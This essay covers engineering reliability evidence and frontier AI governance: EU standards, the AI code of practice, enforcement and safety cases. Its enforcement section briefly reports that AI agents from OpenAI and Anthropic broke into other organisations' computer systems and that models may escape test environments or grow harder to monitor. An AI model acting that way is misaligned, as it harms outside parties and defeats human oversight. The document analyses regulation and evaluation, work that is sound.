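Engineers learn how often ordinary equipment fails from operating history, the accumulated record of use, failures and near misses for a type of system. If 20 out of 2,000 relief valves stuck when maintenance staff tested them last year, engineers can reasonably expect about 1 in 100 similar valves to stick this year. This assumes that equipment of the same type, in similar conditions, will keep failing at about the same rate. Operating history works well for valves because they are numerous and fail often enough for engineers to estimate a rate, but it is much less help with failures so rare that nobody has seen one.

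### How failure records become accepted numbers

One plant rarely sees enough failures of one kind of pump to estimate a rate, so companies pool their records. American nuclear plants report equipment failures to a database that INPO runs, and the NRC uses the reports to publish industry-average figures for pumps, valves and diesel generators. In 1981, Norway's petroleum regulator started a similar project for offshore platforms, called Offshore Reliability Data (OREDA). Oil companies soon took it over, and its first handbook of failure rates came out in 1984.

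Analysts estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation. If pumps of one type have run for 3 million hours and broken down 12 times, the estimated rate is 4 failures per million hours. For equipment that is mostly on standby, such as an emergency generator, analysts divide failed starts by attempted starts. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. A pump with a slight leak still pumps, so OREDA classifies failures by whether they stop the equipment from working or only degrade it.

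A plant can also combine the industry's record with its own. Suppose its analysts treat the industry's record as equivalent to 2 failures in 500,000 hours, and the plant's own pumps have failed 3 times in 250,000 hours. The combined estimate is 5 failures in 750,000 hours, or 6.7 per million hours. The plant's own rate is 12 per million hours, but three failures could partly be bad luck, so the analysts let the industry's record lower the estimate. They have to judge how much weight to give that record, and it should get little if the plant pumps seawater and most of the others pump clean water.

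### Multiplying the layers

Chemical plants often use rounder numbers. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), engineers start with an event that could lead to an accident and multiply its yearly frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. For example, if the control loop that regulates a reactor's pressure fails, an alarm should prompt an operator to act, and if the operator doesn't, a relief valve should open.

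| Step | Assumed value | Events per year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Operator misses the alarm | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails to open | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |

The vessel would therefore burst about once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most 1 time in 10, which an automatic shutdown system at the lowest safety integrity level can provide.

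Practitioners were the first to accept these inputs. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), people at a 1997 conference and workshop agreed that a book should describe the method. A committee of the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety published it in 2001, and a second book in 2015 gave more guidance on which values to use. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets one of the limits. It does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.1 times a year, although a well-maintained loop may do better.

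Multiplying the numbers is legitimate only if each layer fails independently of the others and of the event that started the trouble. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the control loop's own pressure sensor, and faults in that sensor cause half of the loop's failures. In those cases no alarm sounds, so the operator's chance of missing the problem is

*0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55*

and the vessel would burst 0.00055 times a year. The extra layer would now have to reduce the risk 55-fold instead of tenfold, although no number in the table looks wrong.

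This kind of mistake happens in real plants. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol spill from equipment that recovers fuel vapour. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so both failed together. After the Buncefield explosion, the joint task group had proposed using layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable overfill protection must be. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, reported that the authorities found fundamental errors in a sample of the resulting assessments. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined such studies for HSE. Reviewers in those years raised problems including poor data and inconsistent treatment of dependence between layers.

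*Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses, and says that many abuses have become ingrained across the chemical industry. Process Improvement Institute's *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site* gives a practitioner's view that calculated frequencies below about 1 in 1,000 a year are valid only in theory, because the people on a site are a shared cause of failure in layers that look independent. For example, one technician might set both the pressure sensor and the relief valve wrongly. On this view, the example's result of 1 in 10,000 is doubtful. The method can still help a company decide which hazards most need another layer, but the company shouldn't treat the result as a measured accident rate.

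### What a record without failures can show

A pump database contains failures to count. For the most dangerous failures, engineers hope to have none, and they need a way to draw conclusions from a clean record. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e^(−λT)*, so a high rate would make a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

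*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on a system's failure rate is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure that aviation and rail use for catastrophic failures, the system must run for about 3 billion hours without a failure. One system running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, or nearly 1,600 if one failure occurred.

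Even if no Boeing 787 battery had failed in the fleet's first 100,000 flight hours, that record would not have ruled out a failure rate 300 times as high as Boeing predicted.

The bound also assumes that somebody records every failure and that the system and its use stay the same. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, illustrate this with the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case classed a fuel leak as "improbable" because leaks had been rare in the service data. But the incident database may have missed minor leaks, and maintenance staff thought that leaks from fuel couplings were far more common than the data suggested. The Nimrod had also been modified for in-flight refuelling, so part of its service history came from a different fuel system.

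### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Two papers published in 1993 examined how far testing could show that software meets the failure rates required in aviation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

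Testing can still take far too long if developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed the first bug, but on fewer than 0.1 per cent after they had removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

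*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the improvement slows down. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also argued that an observer with no prior opinion about a system that has run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. She needs other evidence to be more confident than that. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably run for a million hours, she essentially has to have believed it before the test.

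One source of prior belief is the development method's record. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, her estimate of the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody could have tested the first ten products for long enough to know that they had succeeded.

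Some people cite these papers to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this defence in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, arguing that without probabilities nobody can settle which development practices give better assurance. They also deny having set a fixed limit for all software. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, though testers then have to trust the simulator and the method used to check the program's answers.

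### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Redundancy seemed to solve the testing problem. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. If the programs fail independently, this happens on about 3 inputs in a trillion, and testers only need to measure each program's failure rate. The assumption was that programs written by separate teams fail independently, which was plausible because people who never talk to each other might be expected to make different mistakes.

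Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

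Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. They did so 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed together. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

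Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. Working independently did not prevent these shared mistakes, because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

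Critics objected that the students had used casual methods and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been reported. A NASA group that included one of the critics later collected the same type of data on 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is a strong reply, although both experiments used small programs.

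Voting still helped. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 1 case in 1,400, and a group of three failed on about 1 in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly 1 in a million. An engineer could therefore justify using three versions, but not estimating their combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 programs. These failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated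 Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five.

Experiments like these can refute independence, but they cannot establish it for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

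### What evidence from before service can add

Airliners nevertheless have an excellent record, and statisticians have tried to explain how certification could have worked. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, starts from a different claim. Engineers cannot show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but careful reviews, analysis and tests might make them 90 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous fault at all. If *p* is the probability that it contains none, and *q* is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight, the chance of surviving *n* flights is

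*p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ*

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate, so with *p* at 0.9, the chance of a clean record never falls below 90 per cent.

That alone is not enough, since a regulator that certifies ten such types should expect one of them to be faulty. Service experience can provide some of the missing confidence. On worst-case assumptions about *q*, a clean record gives good confidence in a total of up to about ten times as many flights. A thousand clean test flights would therefore support confidence in the first 10,000 flights. If those were also clean, they would support confidence in the first 100,000, and three more such steps would extend this to 100 million, a plausible lifetime total for a successful type. A new type starts with few aircraft, so the evidence can grow along with the number of people at risk.

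This explains well how a short test programme could be a reasonable basis for starting service. But the 90 per cent is a judgement, and the earliest passengers fly when there is the least evidence. The argument also depends on airlines reporting faults and regulators getting them corrected. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA did not get the fault corrected in time.

### Downer's account of aviation, and his doubts about nuclear power

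The sociologist John Downer gives experience a larger role in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He agrees that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability that regulators demand of airliners, and argues that airliners achieve it because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from decades of service. A new airliner has much in common with earlier models, so the failures of those models are evidence about the new one. Manufacturers often try a new material in less critical parts first, or wait until military aircraft have used it.

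In 1988, for example, part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. Many small fatigue cracks had joined in a way that engineers had not expected. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a belief that was reasonable at the time but wrong. No test programme can eliminate such beliefs, but the industry could look for the same cracks in other ageing aircraft.

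He doubts that nuclear power can follow the same path. Airliners make more than 30 million flights a year, while the world has only about 440 reactors of varied designs, and no society would accept as many reactor disasters as aviation had crashes. The zero-failure bound supports his doubt. Designers of new reactors commonly predict less than one core melt per 100,000 years of operation. Supporting that figure from experience would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt, or nearly 700 years of running all the world's reactors. The world has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years so far, with several melts.

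His account of aviation is persuasive but hard to test, because the industry both changes designs slowly and certifies them strictly, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Relying on slow change also depends on recognising which changes are small, and adding MCAS to the familiar 737 turned out not to be a small change.

Nuclear engineers can learn from ordinary breakdowns without waiting for a core melt. Pumps and generators fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates and combine them to estimate the chance of a melt. Near misses and peer review provide further lessons. But combining the rates requires assumptions about whether the failures are independent, and one event can cause many failures at once. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

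Building many reactors to one design also helps, because a fault in one is evidence about the rest. When the French operator EDF found cracked pipes at its Civaux plant in 2021, it shut down other reactors of the same design to check them. But one design mistake can affect every reactor that shares the design at once.

A reactor can be acceptably safe without an extremely low chance of a meltdown, if a meltdown does little harm. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advise designing the system around a computer so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept nearly all the dangerous radioactive material inside. At Fukushima, the containments leaked, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Engineers therefore also need evidence about how containment performs in severe accidents, but they have only a few cases to learn from.

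## Which standards, codes and regulators frontier AI has

Developers replace frontier models so quickly that few build up much operating history. Still, by December 2026 frontier AI had some standards, codes of practice and regulators. Most of them set out how a company should organise its safety work, but very few provide a rule for concluding, from tests or other evidence, that a particular model is safe.

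### Standards for managing AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards together. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that support EU law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency, does much of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports.

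| Document | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI | None by itself |
| EN 18286 (2026) | Quality management for suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Presumption of conformity with one article of the EU's AI Act |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and its generative AI profile (2024) | Identifying, measuring and managing AI risks | Voluntary, but a defence under a Texas law |
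| Frontier Model Forum reports | Capability tests, risk thresholds and safeguards | None |

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, and audit itself. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

The certificate supports a conclusion about the company's management, not about its models. An auditor can confirm that the company assessed whether a model might help someone make a weapon, and that a named manager approved the result. But the standard doesn't set a limit on how much help is acceptable. Two companies could look at the same test results, reach opposite decisions about releasing the model, and both keep their certificates. DO-178C also relies on process, but its objectives apply to a specific piece of software,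 and the service record of airliners supports it.

EN 18286 has more legal force. It sets out a quality management system for companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A supplier that follows it can expect authorities to presume compliance with Article 17 of the Act. But Article 17 only requires a quality management system, so authorities do not have to presume that the product is safe. The two bodies plan further standards on subjects including risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

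None of this applies to a frontier model as such. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the high-risk rules apply only when somebody builds a model into a system for one of the listed uses. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models to test its code of practice first. Frontier models therefore have no harmonised standard, and the process of producing one has not started.

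### Who writes the European standards, and how fast

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the first took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect. Partly because the standards were late, lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

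Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, whose partner or liaison status lets them comment on the committee's drafts. Outsiders still find the process hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she had asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations drafting the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations are not binding.

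### American documents and the industry's own

Under NIST's framework, organisations should govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, but they decide how much risk to accept. Its generative AI profile adds more than 200 suggested actions. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies that substantially followed the profile a defence, but it mainly forbids certain intentional misuses of AI. In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", early texts on documentation and testing that standards committees can develop into standards.

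The Frontier Model Forum's reports come closer to what a warrant would contain, because they discuss how developers should test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds. They are also useful records of what the leading companies do. But the Forum's members are all developers, and no users, insurers or members of the public vote on the reports, so they would not qualify as consensus standards under ANSI's rules. OSHA can require a chemical plant to follow documents like these as good practice, but AI developers have no comparable duty.

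### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest thing frontier AI has to an official code. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission and member states then judged it adequate. Unlike a draft of the boiler code, it did not go to a balanced committee for a vote.

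The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that signs this chapter promises to identify the systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not.

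The code calls for "state of the art" methods in many places. These are at the forefront of research and go further than best practice, which the code defines as whatever providers of such models accept as working best at the time. British regulators ask only for good practice. The European test makes sense where ordinary practice may be inadequate, but it weakens the code as a source of accepted warrants. A developer cannot rely on a method just because everyone uses it, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may have to decide which of several new methods counts as the forefront.

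Each signatory must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to what Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal, and few older safety standards require them so directly. But two developers may use different criteria, and the code does not specify how the AI Office should choose between them.

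One part of the code does contain a warrant. A signatory may do less work on a new model if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model must bring no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, and have no known design difference that could raise the risk. European rail law has a similar reference-system route, but it is stricter because the older system must have proved acceptably safe in use. Under the AI code, a model can qualify as a reference partly because it was on the market before the code appeared, although the developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The shortcut is least useful for the most capable new models, because they score higher than any earlier model.

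Most of the leading Western developers had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

### How the code differs from a harmonised standard

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards and codes of practice as similar practical tools, but their legal effects differ. A signatory of the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but does not get the presumption of conformity that a standard would bring. The Commission can still ask whether the signatory has kept its commitments.

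A developer that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies. It can hire lawyers or follow an industry group's guide, but as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes, such independent interpretations carry no presumption of compliance either. An aircraft manufacturer that rejects the accepted ASTM standard is in a somewhat similar position, but it gets a decision from the FAA before it sells any aeroplanes, whereas the AI developer may not hear from the Commission until its model has been in use for months.

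People are still working out what the code means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets one of its ten safety commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study compares these roles with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers developers a checklist. It is much like the interpretations ASME issues, and should make the code easier to apply. It will help an inspector find out who accepted a risk, but not judge whether that person was right to accept it.

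### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

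So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. The AI Office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, and it asked additional questions about models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

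OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them for further information about how they had changed their risk assessments and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

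These cases may show a gap in the law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot regulate a stage of the work that can already cause harm outside the company. Aviation authorities, by contrast, require permission for test flights too.

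In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. Building the capacity to check claims seems more urgent, because without it a regulator can punish a developer for not submitting a declaration but will struggle to tell good declarations from bad ones.

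### Publishing a framework and having it accepted

A company can release a frontier model in the EU, the UK or the United States without any authority first accepting a safety argument for it. The European Commission can evaluate a model, but the developer does not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing it. American states have focused on making developers publish their plans.

| Place | What a developer must do | Main powers of the authorities |
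|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, by the code or other adequate means | Demand information, evaluate, order changes, restrict or recall a model, fine |
| California | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
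| UK | Nothing specific to frontier models | General law |
| US federal government | Nothing specific to releasing a frontier model | General law, such as consumer protection |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, and incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The requirement on standards is much weaker than OSHA's similar rule for chemical plants, which lets an inspector argue that an employer chose the wrong standard. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials cannot reject a threshold under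 SB 53 for being too high.

New York came closer to setting its own test. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the bill with text modelled on California's law. The amended Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them each year. That office could develop the expertise to criticise a developer's framework, but developers will not need its approval.

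The UK and US governments also have bodies that test models, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. Developers give them access by agreement. A bad result may lead a company to delay a release or add safeguards, but neither body can block a release, because no law requires developers to get permission first.

Publishing a framework is still useful, because outsiders can compare it with others, point out weak thresholds, and hold the company to what it wrote. But publication only discloses the warrant a developer uses, and doesn't establish whether anyone else accepts it. When an NRC reviewer approves a topical report, she has examined the reasoning and stated its limits, and the next reactor owner can build on her work.

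### The dispute over safety cases

With no settled standards, researchers turned to safety cases, which let a company propose its own argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for an AI system: that it cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Each needs a different warrant. For example, the first needs a rule that a model which fails certain tests when the developer runs them will also fail when an attacker uses it.

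Buhl and colleagues argued for adapting safety cases to AI in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), citing their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. They admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what a frontier AI safety case would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned them in their frameworks.

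*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) replies that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of design and maintain it until the system retires. They identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests have not found a dangerous capability. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

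They also found a more basic mistake in one published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template links evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. It leaves out the warrant, the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence, so readers cannot challenge that rule.

These criticisms are mostly persuasive. An AI developer makes many choices before testing, such as which data to exclude from training, and a safety case that ignores them loses evidence. Their objection to turning arguments into fixed standards is less persuasive. They think it defeats the purpose of a flexible safety case, but British regulators do something similar whenever they recognise a repeated solution as good practice, and they keep it flexible by allowing alternatives. Feakins and colleagues also name the lack of standards as one of the biggest difficulties, because a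 frontier developer has to invent the detailed safety requirements that companies in other industries can derive from regulations and standards.

Their proposal for dealing with extreme risks also needs work. They observe that if a model has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the severity seems infinite, so the usual method of multiplying probability by severity is useless. They suggest using ALARP instead, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so a developer applying the test could never stop reducing the risk. HSE's bands of tolerable risk would help to set a limit, but no authority has defined such bands for frontier AI.

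*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on what is different about AI. Classical safety cases assume that engineers specify a system, build it to the specification, and know how its parts can fail. With AI, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may change the model without telling the company that uses it. There is often no correct answer to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Many of these baselines, Lee and colleagues note, were never formally certified, so a railway could not use them as reference systems.

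One proposal classifies claims, arguments and evidence, provides templates for common problems, and applies them to a government system for evaluating tenders. Shared terms would help, since two teams may mean different things by "robustness claim". But a template organises an argument without making its warrants more reliable, and a system for evaluating tenders is very different from a model that might help build a weapon.

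The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both recommend that developers start early and update the case as the system changes. They differ mainly on how much of the old method still applies to AI. Neither group has yet shown on a real frontier model that its version leads to better decisions.

Other critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, as appears to have happened with the Nimrod safety case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod case suggests that even an industry with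 long experience of safety cases doesn't always do this.

Older industries have not proved that safety cases work, either. Habli, who co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, pointed out with other colleagues in 2020 that there was little evidence that safety cases are effective anywhere. As with DO-178C, a good accident record does not show how much the method contributed. The lack of evidence is a poor reason to give up on safety cases for AI, because the alternatives have no better evidence behind them, but it weakens any argument that AI should adopt safety cases because they have worked elsewhere.

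### Speed, secrecy and antitrust law

Many developers would say that AI changes too fast for any of these routes. EN 18286 took more than three years, and aviation's machine-learning standard is still a draft after seven years. A detailed standard for testing frontier models might be out of date by the time a committee approved it.

Older industries have ways to shorten the wait for a new standard. ASME issues code cases between editions, and the FAA accepts new methods for a single project. The EU's code, written in under a year, is a fast substitute for a standard. A committee could standardise the parts that change slowly, such as how to report a test or how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and leave the thresholds to shorter documents. This would let people compare two developers' results, though it would not produce a complete warrant.

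Secrecy is harder to deal with because developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how a model could help make a weapon might itself be dangerous, and competitors would like to know how a model was trained. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. The European model reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The NRC faces the same problem with fuel suppliers. Its reviewers read the complete topical report, and the supplier publishes a version without the proprietary parts alongside the NRC's evaluation. Readers can see what the regulator accepted and within what limits, even if they cannot check every number. AI developers could do the same, but only if a regulator wrote evaluations of their reports.

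Competition law is a further obstacle. Companies that want a shared warrant have to talk to each other, and competitors who agree on when or how to release products may be breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

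Altman's view fits the history of standards better, at least for technical work. Rival boiler makers have sat on ASME's committees for more than a century without a general antitrust exemption. ASME lost the Hydrolevel case, but over a letter that no committee had voted on. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is much like agreeing on how to test a pressure vessel. Agreeing to delay releases is closer to limiting output, so Amodei's worry has more force there. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

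A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay if it notifies the authorities of its work, but it does not extend this limit to the companies whose engineers sit on the committees. A developer's lawyers may therefore still advise it to stay out of meetings where its rivals discuss which models are too dangerous to release.

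## What tests, incidents and use can show about frontier AI

Most of the evidence in a frontier developer's safety argument comes from tests. If a model has failed at dangerous tasks under serious testing, the developer can argue from the inability warrant, the rule that such a model cannot do those tasks in use. Once a model can do serious harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop it, or rely on the test-to-deployment warrant, the rule that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well after release.

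### When a model fails a dangerous task

If testers ask a model to break into a copy of a bank's network and it succeeds, they know it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. The backing for inferring inability from failure (the inability warrant) is therefore evidence about the testers' effort, such as how often they tried, whether specialists wrote the prompts, and whether they gave the model extra training on the task.

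Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If the model succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and may need only one.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument that includes a safety margin. In it, a hypothetical developer sets limits on dangerous capabilities and leaves a buffer for later improvements. The buffer allows for a year of better prompts and supporting software, and for further training that uses over 10 per cent of the original computing power. If improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. The size of the buffer is a judgement, like the multiple in the water test for pressure vessels, but no equivalent of burst tests supports it.

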